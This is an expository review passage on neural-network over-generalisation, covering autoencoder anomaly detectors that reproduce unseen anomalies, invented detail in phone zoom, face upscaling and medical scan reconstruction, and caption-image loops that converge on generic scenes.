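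A network that falls back on the best constant prediction can still give a highly confident answer. If 95 per cent of the training photographs show harmless moles, a classifier that falls back on the label frequencies will give an unfamiliar mark a 95 per cent probability of being harmless. An age-estimating network trained with squared error will fall back on the average age with no indication of uncertainty, whereas one that also predicts a standard deviation could report a wide range.

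Hein and colleagues trained a default response directly, by adding noise images to the training set and training the network to give all labels equal probability on them. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, confidence on similar noise fell from 82.5 to 10 per cent, while the error rate on familiar pictures stayed at 8.87 per cent. Confidence on house numbers also fell, from 80.0 to 32.7 per cent, but confidence on unfamiliar photographs from CIFAR-100 hardly changed, going from 76.4 to 76.1 per cent.

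*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes a network with an extra label that the network comes to favour as inputs move far from the training data. It includes a proof that confidence in the ordinary labels cannot become arbitrarily high on such inputs. The result for ReLU networks concerns inputs multiplied by ever larger numbers, so it offers little protection against an unfamiliar photograph of normal brightness.

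## Anomaly-detection tests in which networks copy what they never saw

Anomaly detectors that use an autoencoder trained only on normal items depend on over-generalisation. They measure how badly the network reproduces each new item x:

‖x − f(x)‖²

Anomaly detectors that use autoencoders flag an item if the difference between its picture and the network's reconstruction is above a threshold. If the network turns a cracked bottle into an intact one, the crack shows up in that difference. If the network copies the crack, the detector misses it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) traces early evidence for the method to 2014 and warns that autoencoders sometimes reproduce unfamiliar inputs well. The method has therefore been testing over-generalisation for more than a decade, on many kinds of data and with mixed results.

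Successful anomaly detection does not prove over-generalisation, because a large reconstruction error shows only that the output is not a copy of the input. The output could be a normal item, a blur or noise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) even uses a network that in theory returns every input exactly. Its errors come from the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and the researchers deliberately enlarge them when the network's internal values are unusual.

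*Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) describes ten autoencoders that flag a star when several of them reproduce its spectrum badly. Using several networks guards against a chance error in one, but the method still misses an unusual star if all ten reproduce it well.

Researchers usually score a detector by the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher error than a randomly chosen normal item. This detection score is 50 per cent for guessing and 100 per cent for perfect separation.

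### Perfect copies far from the data

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, show that an anomaly can have zero error however far it is from the training data. They begin with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the d directions in which the data vary most and projects every point onto the flat surface they span. If the columns of a matrix V hold these directions, and the data have an average of zero, the output is

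f(x) = VVᵀx

Any point on the surface has the form a = Vc, where c lists its d coordinates. The columns of V have length 1 and are at right angles, so VᵀV is the identity matrix and

f(a) = VVᵀVc = Vc = a

Because c has no upper limit, the surface includes points arbitrarily far from every training example, all with zero error.

A fully trained linear autoencoder projects onto the same surface. Its encoder may use different coordinates from those in V, but its decoder reverses the change. Constant offsets only shift the surface so that it passes through the average of the data.

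ReLU networks can have the same fault. Suppose the normal points lie on the diagonal between (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the network has one ReLU unit in the middle:

h = max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/2), f(x) = (h, h)

| Input | Output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), a normal point | (2, 2) | 0 |
| (3, 1), near the data | (2, 2) | 1 |
| (100, 100), far along the diagonal | (100, 100) | 0 |
| (−100, −100), far the other way | (0, 0) | 10,000 |

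The detector can flag a point 1.4 units from the diagonal but misses one 137 units beyond the last training point. Feeding the output back in would not help, because every point on this half of the diagonal is a fixed point and none is an attractor.

### Experiments in two dimensions

Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on two-dimensional points. The layers had 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units, so the network had to compress every point to a single number. The training points formed one cluster, two clusters or a parabola, with 100 points in each cluster and 100 along the parabola. They then mapped the regions where the mean squared error was below 0.1.

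With ReLU units and one cluster, the network had a region well outside the data where the error was lower than in much of the area the normal points occupied. The parabola produced even larger such regions, including in a deeper network with up to 100 units per layer. Bouman and Heskes attribute these regions to the tendency of ReLU networks to become linear beyond the data. With two clusters, the network also reproduced points in the gap between them. Bouman and Heskes suspect that the weights of the units responsible had hardly changed during training.

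Sigmoid units kept the low-error region roughly within the bounds of the data when there was a single cluster. With two clusters, however, a strip of fairly low error ran between them. Many points in the strip had lower errors than some normal points, though none had a lower error than every normal point.

### Digits that nobody drew

Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder, whose middle layer had only two numbers, on MNIST images of the digits 4, 5 and 7. They turned a grid of points in that layer into pictures, fed the pictures back into the network and measured the reconstruction errors. One picture had an error of 0.014, whereas the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. These are presumably totals over all pixels, since an average over pixels with values between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. The picture shared features with the training digits but did not look like any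 of them.

A network trained on 0s and 1s reproduced a mixture of the two with an error of 0.022, while its error on the training digits was at least 1.61. The network also had low error on 1s drawn at an unusual slant, which a user would probably want it to accept.

The search covered only pictures the network can produce, so it shows that such anomalies exist but not how often the network would copy a real foreign digit. Bouman and Heskes also found that the problem depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. Low-error regions sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next.

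In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the network for 4s, 5s and 7s and tested it on the other seven digits. Its detection score was 86.6 per cent, so it ranked most unfamiliar digits correctly.

They also built a version with a second autoencoder nested inside the first. This let them check both the error in the final picture and how much the inner network changed the values it received. They set the thresholds so that the two checks together flagged about 5 per cent of normal digits.

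| Foreign digit | Flagged by picture error (%) | Missed by both checks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.5 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 95.2 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 87.6 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 82.7 | 16.5 |
| 6 | 58.1 | 36.4 |
| 1 | 12.3 | 39.6 |
| 9 | 10.1 | 87.0 |

The 9s probably went undetected because they resemble 4s and 7s. The network often made the 1s look like 7s, a normal digit, yet the picture error caught only 12 per cent of them. A 1 and a narrow 7 differ in few pixels, so a detector can miss an anomaly even when the network does not copy it.

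### Has the network learned to copy everything?

A network may miss anomalies because it has learned the identity map, which copies any input to the output. You, Cui and colleagues (2022) call this the "identical shortcut" in *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection*. They trained networks to reproduce features that an image-recognition network had extracted from MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material. When one network handled all 15 categories, its error on normal items kept falling, but detection improved only for a while and then became much worse. When they trained a separate fully connected network for each category, detection kept improving.

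A fully connected layer can copy any features if its weights form the identity matrix. An attention layer can use learned queries, which are fixed patterns that it compares with its input. You et al. argue that such a layer is less likely to copy anomalies because training fits the queries to normal features. When they removed the queries from a transformer, its detection score fell by 18.1 percentage points.

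Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, reply that a network with a narrow enough middle layer cannot implement the identity map, which copies every input exactly. They consider linear layers that reduce D values to d and then expand them back to D. To copy every input, the product of the two weight matrices must be the D-by-D identity matrix. This gives D² equations for 2Dd weights, so Cai and colleagues conclude that copying is impossible if d is less than D/2. In fact, any d below D rules it out, because the output can vary in at most d independent directions.

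The experiments show how much the width of the middle layer matters. The table gives detection scores, in per cent, for two collections of medical images.

| Numbers in the middle layer | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 60.5 | 86.5 |
| 32 | 62.8 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 67.5 | 85.9 |
| 4 | 72.9 | 70.8 |
| 1 | 66.5 | 36.6 |

The best width was 4 for the X-rays and 32 for the brain scans, which vary more from one healthy person to another. With a width of 1, the network tended to reproduce scans with tumours better than healthy ones. Cai and colleagues chose the widths using test results, which requires known anomalies, and they describe this as a limitation.

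The proof rules out a network that copies every image, but a network could still copy a particular anomaly. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their networks still reproduced some diseased areas, and Bouman and Heskes found near-perfect copies from networks with only two numbers in the middle layer.

A network without a narrow layer doesn't necessarily learn to copy any input. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, widened the middle layer or added shortcuts around it. Shortcuts raised the detection score from 68.6 to 81.6 per cent for networks trained on CIFAR photographs and tested on house numbers, but lowered it from 98.6 to 91.2 per cent for networks trained on clothing and tested on digits. They conclude that these networks had not learned the identity map. However, they trained the image networks for only 20 passes through the data,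 and You and colleagues saw detection get worse only after some training, so longer runs might have given a different result.

### Shared features and oversized surfaces

Normal and foreign pictures also share simple features such as edges and smooth areas, and a network that has learned to reproduce these features can use them to copy pictures it has never seen. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to its middle layer, on sharp photographs. Its squared error on heavily blurred photographs was about a ninth of its error on sharp ones, because a blurred photograph contains only the smooth parts that the network reproduces best. As a result, the detection score for blur was 13.3 per cent, far worse than guessing.

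Another explanation is that the network can reproduce a wider range of pictures than the normal ones. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes the problem as a low-error region that extends beyond the training data. In Bouman and Heskes's diagonal example, this region continues past the data, and in their mixture of a 0 and a 1, it fills a gap in the data.

Yamaç and colleagues show why linear networks must fill such gaps. If a linear network reproduces every point on two crossing lines, it must also reproduce every sum of those points, and the sums fill a plane. In a test with anomalies in that plane, a linear network had about the same error for normal points and anomalies, and its detection score was 45.6 per cent. A ReLU network's outputs stayed closer to the two lines, and it detected all the anomalies.

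These explanations can all apply to the same network. In the extreme case, the network learns the identity map and the surface includes every possible image. The narrow-layer proof rules this out but places few constraints on the shape of a smaller surface.

### Remedies and their costs

Gong, Liu and colleagues built a network that can use only stored normal patterns. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (2019) describes how it compares the input's middle-layer values z with a list of learned patterns mᵢ and replaces z with

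ẑ = Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(cos(z, mᵢ))

where cos is cosine similarity. The network sets small weights to zero so that it uses only a few patterns. This resembles the exact denoiser's weighted average of training images, except that the network learns the patterns and blends them before drawing the picture. When they trained it on 5s and gave it a 9, it drew a 5 of similar shape, whereas an ordinary autoencoder reproduced the 9 fairly well.

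Detection improved slightly on MNIST, from 96.2 to 97.5 per cent, and more on CIFAR-10, from 57.1 to 60.9 per cent. Bouman and Heskes object that the memory makes the network harder to train and much worse at reproducing its input. In Cai and colleagues' tests on a second set of brain scans, a network with a memory scored 63.9 per cent, compared with 82.6 per cent for a plain autoencoder with a middle layer of the same width. The memory can also take up a lot of storage. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that in one design of this kind, storage grows in proportion to the number of product categories.

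Training on artificial anomalies gives the network examples of what it should not copy. Yamaç and colleagues damage a normal image s to make s̃, feed s̃ to the network and train its output ŝ to reduce

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

where d measures distance and α sets how strongly the training pushes. The first part pulls the output towards the clean image. The second pushes it away from the damaged one until it is far enough away.

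Training networks on good photographs damaged by blur, noise, resampling and compression raised the average detection score over 16 tests from 50.4 to 92.9 per cent. The tests also included rain and underwater murk, which were new to the networks, so the benefit was not limited to the kinds of damage used in training. However, the squared error on clean photographs was about 90 times that of the plain autoencoder, whose error was tiny.

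What a network learns from artificial anomalies may not transfer to real ones. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) warns that artificial anomalies have to match the real ones, which nobody knows in advance. *Learning Unified Reference Representation for Unsupervised Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes the risk that a network learns to remove only the artificial noise and leaves real defects in place.

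A third way to force the output back to normal is to use a diffusion model. In the method described in *Conditional diffusion models for guided anomaly detection in brain images* (2025), the detector adds noise to a scan and a model trained on healthy scans removes it, which is meant to replace any lesion with healthy tissue. *MIRTO* (2026) reports that such models tend either to copy the lesion or to generate healthy tissue that differs from the patient's own. The outcome depends on how much noise the detector adds, as it does with the paintings in SDEdit.

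Recent scores on MVTec AD are close together. *RcAE* (2025) reports 98.9 per cent for an autoencoder that repeatedly processes its own output, 98.0 per cent for DRAEM, which trains on artificial anomalies, and 97.2 to 98.7 per cent for three diffusion methods. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent for a network that rebuilds each picture's features from templates. All these methods detect most of the defects in MVTec AD, but the scores do not measure how closely the methods' outputs resemble normal products.

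Forcing the output towards normal patterns can also go wrong when one network handles many products. *BoRAD* (2026) uses the term "mis-reconstruction" for cases where the network rebuilds an item from one category with patterns from another. Even an undamaged item can then have a large error.

### Why the same network can pull in noise and copy an anomaly

An autoencoder with two numbers in its middle layer can output only images that lie on a two-dimensional surface. Random pixels almost never lie near that surface, so the network must output a different image. If the network was trained only on 4s and 7s, a 9 may still lie close to the surface, and then the network hardly changes it. The same network can therefore over-generalise from noise and still fail to detect the 9 as an anomaly.

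Noise is also easy to detect in practice. Yamaç and colleagues' plain autoencoder separated noisy photographs from clean ones perfectly. It scored only 56.8 per cent at detecting blur, because it reproduced blurred photographs almost as well as sharp ones. The noise result shows that the autoencoder's errors were larger for noisy photographs, but not that it removed the noise.

Narrow layers limit the number of directions in which a network's output can vary, but not how far it can vary in each. Bounded outputs limit that distance. Sigmoid units kept the output from extending too far in Bouman and Heskes's single-cluster experiment, and Shrivastava's networks all had bounded outputs. For images, the limits on brightness rule out anomalies far along a line, but they don't prevent blends. The network that reproduced the mixture of a 0 and a 1 also had a sigmoid output layer.

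The effect of training noise depends on its form. In Zeno and colleagues' example with two clean points, even slight noise stopped the smallest-weight network from copying distant inputs. But when Yamaç and colleagues trained their digit detector to remove noise, its score rose only from 89.3 to 89.5 per cent. *MIRTO* cites evidence from brain scans that the strength of the noise and the size of its patches largely determine how well such detectors work, and that a simple denoising autoencoder trained with coarse noise can compete with much more complex models. Coarse noise probably helps because removing fine speckles does not teach a network to remove something as large as a tumour.

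The diagonal example suggests another reason. Noise that moves points sideways only trains the network to return them to the line, which it already does. To learn where the line should stop, the network must be trained with noise that pushes points past the ends of the data.

How closely the networks fit their training images is a more important difference between the two groups of experiments than the number of images. Radhakrishnan et al. trained until the error was almost zero, whereas Cai et al.'s narrow networks did not fit their X-rays exactly, since widening the middle layer kept reducing the error. The number of images does not separate the groups by itself, because Radhakrishnan et al. stored up to 2,000 images as attractors and Cai et al. trained their detectors on between 1,000 and about 4,200. The variety of the images matters too. You et al. saw copying when they mixed 15 categories,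 and Zhang et al.'s deep convolutional networks also copied unfamiliar images when the training set was large.

Most detectors pass an input through the network once, but the clearest cases of noise turning into training images need many passes. If Radhakrishnan and colleagues' MNIST network were used as a detector, it might miss anomalies after one pass, because it nearly copies new digits, and might flag normal digits after many passes, because by then it has replaced them with training digits.

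*RcAE* reports a milder version of this trade-off. Parts of the defects were still visible after three passes. Five passes mostly removed the defects but also removed some of the product's normal texture, and the system needed an additional network to restore it.

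## Invented detail in phone cameras, photo enhancers and medical scans

Phone cameras, photo enhancers and medical scanners often have to produce an image from measurements that do not fully determine it. If x is the true scene and A stands for the way the device records it, the measurement is

y = Ax + noise

and many different images fit the same y. A network chooses among them according to what it learned from its training images. If the result contains structure that was never there, or lacks structure that was, researchers call the error a hallucination.

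These systems are a less direct test of over-generalisation than a network trained on a thousand digits. Most learn from large and varied collections, and the output still depends on the input, so a blurred fence comes out as a sharper fence. The evidence about consumer products consists mostly of individual pictures, because manufacturers publish little about how their networks work and people report striking failures more often than ordinary successes. Medical researchers can get better evidence by comparing a fast scan with a complete one of the same patient.

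### A face from 256 pixels

In 2020, researchers at Duke University presented PULSE, a program that turns a 16-by-16-pixel picture of a face into one of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so each original pixel becomes a block of 4,096. PULSE uses the small picture as a target for a separate face generator, as Gizmodo explained, rather than sharpening it directly. According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, it adjusts the generated face step by step to match the target. If each small pixel records the average of its block, the target fixes only the block's average colour, and the generator supplies everything else.

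PULSE turned a low-resolution picture of Barack Obama into an image of a white man, The Verge (2020) reported. The output was a new image similar to the generator's usual faces, and it could match the input closely while still showing the wrong person. PULSE can only return faces that its generator can produce, so if the generator produces white faces more readily, PULSE will tend to return them. This one example does not show how often this happens.

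The Duke researchers had said that PULSE could not identify anyone. SciTechDaily reports that they described its outputs as new faces that do not exist but look real. To test it, they asked 40 people to rate 1,440 images from PULSE and five other methods on a scale of one to five. According to Duke Today (2020), PULSE did best and scored almost as high as good photographs of real people. The ratings measured how convincing the images looked, not whether they resembled the person in the original photograph.

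### The moon through a phone

In March 2023, a Reddit user called ibreakphotos blurred a picture of the moon until its fine detail was gone, displayed it on a computer screen and photographed the screen with a Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra. The phone's photograph showed lunar detail that the picture on the screen lacked. PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023) described the test.

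Samsung says that its cameras recognise the moon, combine more than ten images and then apply a detail enhancement engine based on deep learning. Combining images can recover real detail from the actual moon because each exposure records slightly different information. A blurred picture on a screen has no fine detail to recover, so any that appears in the photo probably comes from the deep learning engine. PhoneArena reports that Samsung trained its moon detection system on pictures of the moon's different phases.

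Samsung said in a statement quoted by Android Authority that the phone "does not apply any image overlaying". This is compatible with the test result, since Radhakrishnan and colleagues' autoencoders reproduced training photographs from noise using only their weights, without keeping a separate copy of any photograph. But outsiders cannot tell whether Samsung's network has memorised the moon or sharpens craters in general. The moon always shows nearly the same side to the Earth, so a memorised moon and a correct new picture of it would look much alike.

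Users can turn the feature off. According to BGR's *Samsung Attempts To Explain Its Fake Moon Photos*, Samsung also promised to reduce the "potential confusion" between photographing the real moon and photographing an image of it. That would address the situation in the Reddit test, but the network could still add learned detail to photographs of the real moon.

### Zoom with a diffusion model

Google openly uses a diffusion model in its Pixel 10 Pro phones, released in 2025. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* describes a model that runs on the phone in a single step and sharpens pictures at up to 100 times magnification. The longest lens magnifies five times, so a picture at 100 times uses about one four-hundredth of the lens's field of view. Google says the system rebuilds the distant image with "new, detail-rich pixels". Android Authority contrasts this with Google's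 earlier zoom, which extracted real detail from tiny shifts between several exposures.

Android Authority showed a passenger jet photographed at 100x zoom, with very thin wings and an engine that was not attached to the wing. The jet is still recognisable, but the model assembled its parts wrongly. Distant parts of the picture might have developed independently, which is how Kamb and Ganguli explain generated trousers with three legs. Another possible cause is mode interpolation, in which a network produces something between two kinds of training image. One photograph is not enough to tell these possible causes apart.

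PhoneArena reported a user's picture in which the phone had produced text unrelated to the original. In Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos*, the reviewer compared a Pixel moon photograph with one from a telescope and found the craters convincing but not entirely accurate. The reviewer was pleased with the wood grain of a fence and the texture of flowers. Android Authority mentions a cityscape at 30x zoom that came out much sharper. None of these reports gives an error rate, because the reviewers chose their subjects and mostly judged the results by eye.

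Google does not apply the diffusion model to people, which reduces the risk of replacing a real face with a plausible invented one, as PULSE did.

### Medical scans with missing measurements

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures how strongly the image contains various wave patterns, from broad to fine, and a computer adds the patterns together to produce the image. Measuring only a quarter or an eighth of the patterns makes the scan faster, but a network then has to estimate the rest.

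In *Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems*, Sprunck, Pereyra and Liaudat (2025) used a diffusion model trained on brain scans to reconstruct images of knees. They report that the model often added the folds of the brain's surface to the knee images. This is over-generalisation with a partly informative input, so the output was still a knee despite the added brain features.

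Glaszner and Zach (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, seem at first to contradict this. They trained diffusion models on 30,000 celebrity portraits and used them to reconstruct MRI scans of knees and brains, and computed tomography (CT) scans of chests and heads. The portrait models consistently outperformed models trained on medical scans when tested on kinds of scan unfamiliar to both. They often outperformed the knee models even on ordinary knee scans, the kind the knee models had been trained on.

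The reconstruction method explains much of this success. After each change by the network, it corrects the image x with

x ← x + λA*(y − Ax)

where A* converts a mismatch in the measurements back into a change to the image. With λ = 1, the standard setting, the correction essentially restores every wave pattern that the scanner measured, and the network determines only the others. With λ = 0, the measurements have no influence and the network simply generates a portrait.

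Faces appeared in the knee scans only when λ was very small. The method applies the correction about 500 times, so even λ = 0.01 has a large total effect. At that value, each correction removes 1 per cent of the remaining mismatch, so 500 of them would remove more than 99 per cent if the network changed nothing in between.

Portraits and scans also have similar small-scale structure. Glaszner and Zach compared six image collections and found that their average images looked very different, but differences between neighbouring pixels followed similar patterns. They also varied how much of the image each network could use. On unfamiliar scans, networks limited to small areas generally did better than those that could connect distant parts of the image. When a knee-trained network reconstructed knee scans of a different type, all but the smallest version left fine false lines.

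The amount of noise may explain why Sprunck and colleagues found brain folds in images of knees. Glaszner and Zach simulated measurements without noise, so their method could require its images to match the measurements exactly. Sprunck and colleagues used noisy measurements and, for some reconstructions, doubled the noise as part of a test. Noisier measurements rule out fewer images, so the network determines more of the result. The two studies also used different algorithms and training scans, so noise is probably not the only reason.

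Smaller errors can matter more to a patient than brain folds in a knee scan, which any radiologist would notice. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces two examples from earlier work, one in which the reconstruction added a groove to the surface of a brain and another in which it removed signs of torn cartilage in a knee. The paper uses such cases to motivate a method for provoking errors on purpose, so they don't show how common the errors are. In *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (2026), networks meant only to remove noise produced false lesions in one scan and false signs of abnormal blood flow in another.

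### Counting false structures

The usual quality scores average the error over a whole image, so missing a small lesion hardly changes them. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) considered a network that erased a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, about the size of a 4.6-millimetre cube. Under their assumptions about the remaining error, they calculated that the most common score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, would change by about 0.03 decibels, equivalent to an increase of about 0.7 per cent in the mean squared error.

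Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, developed a more local measure at the US Food and Drug Administration. It compares small patches of the restored image with the same patches of a reference image made from complete data. For each patch, it separates coarse detail from fine detail and calculates

FRC(q) = Σ f₁f₂* / √(Σ|f₁|² Σ|f₂|²)

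where f₁ and f₂ are the strengths of the wave patterns in the two patches, the star marks the complex conjugate, and the sums cover all patterns of fineness q. The result is close to 1 where the patches agree. At finer levels of detail the agreement eventually breaks down, and the method flags a patch if this happens too early.

For CT, Kc and colleagues set the cut-off at about a third of the finest detail the image could hold. They chose it using errors they had marked by hand in five images, after consulting a medical officer. These images came from the same patient as the test, so the cut-off may work better for that patient than for others.

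They trained networks on smooth-looking CT images from six patients to restore images with a quarter of the normal resolution in each direction. They then tested the networks on two versions of one patient's scan, one processed in the same smooth style and the other in a sharper style. The table shows the percentage of 12,032 patches that the measure flagged.

| Method | Smooth images, as in training | Sharp images |
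|---|---|---|
| Simple interpolation | 36.8 | 39.0 |
| First network (SRGAN) | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Second network (SR-WGAN) | 4.2 | 7.5 |

Both networks made substantially more errors on the unfamiliar style. Unfamiliarity is a better explanation for most of the increase than sharp images being harder to restore, because interpolation, which does not learn from examples, got only slightly worse.

The measure flags lost detail as well as invented structures, so the interpolation figures mostly reflect blurring. By this count, the networks were far more accurate than interpolation, but their errors could look like anatomy. In one CT image, a network turned a continuous loop of bowel into two. In another, a network made fatty tissue appear as air, which radiologists look for because even a small amount in the wrong place can be a warning sign.

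The MRI test in the same paper is weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on adult brains restored scans of four children, and the measure flagged 21.9 per cent of 196 patches. It flagged 21.4 per cent for a conventional method that was not trained on adult brains. Without results for the network on adult scans, we cannot tell how much of its error came from switching from adults to children.

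Another proposed measure, the hallucination index, uses the Hellinger distance to compare the overall distribution of values in the restored and reference images. In Kc and colleagues' MRI test, this distance was lower, meaning better, for the network working from a third of the data than for ordinary reconstruction from nearly all the data. Yet the patch measure flagged only 1 per cent of patches in the ordinary reconstruction. An earlier version of the nuclear medicine report (2025) recommends calculating the index over smaller areas, which would make local errors harder to miss.

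### Tests with doctors and microscopes

Few studies check whether quality scores agree with doctors' judgements. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found that only 18, or 6.8 per cent, recorded both a quality score and human readers' assessment of the same data. The true figure may be higher, because they classified studies from titles, abstracts and index terms. Their review does not estimate how often hospital scanners erase or invent lesions.

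Tests in which doctors read the scans can show a benefit from the network. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (2025) compared two learned methods, one of which also increased resolution. Three readers looked for tumours that had spread to the brain. Their average detection score was 0.842 with the higher-resolution method and 0.797 with the other. Their false alarms fell from 332 to 244 in total, while the share of tumours they found did not change significantly. If the extra detail had included many convincing false tumours, false alarms should have risen. The study did not compare either method with a conventional reconstruction.

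The quality of the measurements limits what a network can do. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that networks can preserve or improve the visibility of faint lesions when doctors reduce the radiation dose moderately. With larger reductions, small lesions can fade even though the image looks less noisy.

Microscopy gives similarly mixed results. DeepCristae is a network trained to restore images of the inner folds of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Its developers warn in *DeepCristae, a CNN for the restoration of mitochondria cristae* (2025) that using it on other specimens may give invalid results. *A lightweight deep learning framework for fast, real-time super-resolution fluctuation imaging* (2026) describes networks trained only on microtubules, the thin tubes that help cells keep their shape, that did almost as well on mitochondria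 and on filaments of the protein actin. This fits Glaszner and Zach's view that networks can transfer to new subjects if they rely on small-scale structure.

Virtual staining changes the image more. A network takes a picture of unstained tissue and adds the colours that chemical dyes would produce. In *Label-Free Whole Slide Virtual Multi-Staining Using Dual-Excitation Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Microscopy* (2025), pathologists judged images without knowing their origin. They labelled virtual stains as chemical 18 times, as virtual once and as uncertain 11 times. They labelled chemical stains as chemical 17 times, as virtual once and as uncertain 12 times. They also rated diagnostic quality, and the study concludes that the virtual stains preserved it. The guesses about origin add little to that conclusion, since a network that invented realistic cells would also pass such a test.

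### Passing pictures through captions

Repetition has a strong effect in large commercial-style systems as well as in small autoencoders. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected Stable Diffusion XL, which draws pictures from text, to LLaVA, which describes pictures in words. LLaVA described each picture in at most 50 words, and Stable Diffusion XL drew the next picture from that caption. They ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 varied prompts at seven settings for the randomness of the captions, for a total of 700 runs.

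One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. It moved to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and ended with a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues called the results "visual elevator music" and sorted the final captions into 12 groups.

They measured change by the cosine distance between numerical summaries of the captions, which is 0 for identical summaries and about 1 for unrelated ones. By the end, captions were 0.85 to 0.87 from their starting points. The 100 original prompts, chosen to be as different as possible, were about 0.90 from one another on average, so the loops kept very little of the original subject.

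The number 12 deserves less weight. The grouping method would divide any set of captions into groups, and the researchers chose the number by finding where adding more groups stopped helping much. When they analysed each randomness setting separately, the best number was usually higher. The final pictures are stronger evidence, because bridges, lone trees and rooms with three tall windows recur across runs with unrelated starting points.

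The researchers repeated the experiment 40 times with each of the 16 pairings of four image generators and four captioning models. The pictures again ended up in groups of similar scenes. The choice of captioning model accounted for 13.6 per cent of the variation in how much captions changed from round to round, and the choice of image generator for 0.2 per cent.

The captions may cause part of the convergence. A fifty-word caption leaves out most of a picture, so each round loses detail that the image generator has to replace. The instructions also asked for a description in "vivid, artistic terms", which could make an ordinary scene more dramatic. Hintze and colleagues acknowledge that the word limit may strengthen the effect. They tried longer captions but could not compare the results, because their distance measure behaves differently for texts of different lengths.

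These scenes resemble attractors because many starting points lead to the same few outcomes. But every round adds fresh randomness, so the loop does not settle on one exact picture. After about 20 rounds, successive captions still differed by 0.13 to 0.22, depending on the setting. The loop is closer to Shrivastava's sampling with added noise, in which an 8 later became a 6. In longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, which Hintze and colleagues did not study systematically, the loops mostly kept producing similar images but occasionally jumped to another scene.

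They suggest that the scenes reflect what is common in the training data, such as stock photographs and tourist pictures, but they did not examine the data or search for matching training images. The outputs appear to be new images of familiar kinds. The experiment started from meaningful sentences, so it does not show what the loop would do with random noise.

Two other studies found that such loops settle to some extent. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) started from photographs and found that the sequences often contained repeating cycles. From the tenth round onwards, fewer than 40 per cent of the sequences that began with toilets still showed a toilet. Fire hydrants disappeared in a similar way, but people, elephants, trains and apples did not. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*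 (2026), the similarity between successive images was generally above 0.75 from the second round. High similarity from one round to the next can also mean slow drift, as it did for most of the photographs in López Amado and colleagues' experiment.

### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to keep the output consistent with the measurements. In Glaszner and Zach's experiment, this prevented a network trained only on faces from drawing faces in knees. But it cannot correct details that the device did not measure, and Mai and colleagues point out that false structure can lie entirely in that missing data. PULSE has the same weakness, because the white man's face and Obama's can shrink to nearly the same 256 pixels.

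Sprunck and colleagues developed a check for the network's influence. It makes two copies of the measurements, adds more noise to one than to the other, and reconstructs several images from each. The two sets of images look similar if the scan is of a familiar kind, but differ more if it isn't, because the network fills in different details. The method needs examples of familiar scans to set the threshold for a warning, but it doesn't need a complete reference scan of the patient.

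With the brain-trained model, the check flagged all 50 knee scans. It also wrongly flagged 4 per cent of brain scans when the scanner measured a quarter of the data, and none when it measured an eighth. Less obvious differences from the training images were harder to detect. For a model trained on photographs of faces, the check flagged 87 per cent of faces from works of art when the blur was slight, but only 60 per cent when it was strong. Invented detail is more likely under strong blur because the network has more to fill in, so the check missed more cases where the risk was higher. It also assesses the whole image and does not mark which parts are false.

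*CHEM* (2025) argues that users need to know which regions of an image are at risk. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) suggests displaying maps of uncertainty or possible hallucinations next to the scan. One way to make such a map is to reconstruct the image several times and mark where the results differ. This works only if the reconstructions vary when the data fit more than one image. Kim and Lee's face generator produced almost the same face in four attempts from a small picture that many faces would fit, so a map based on those attempts would have shown little uncertainty.

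Retraining the network is another way to look for unstable details. Ten versions of DeepCristae, trained on different samples from the same 24 images, gave consistent results. This makes it less likely that the restored folds depend on chance in the training, but all ten could share an error from the images or the design.

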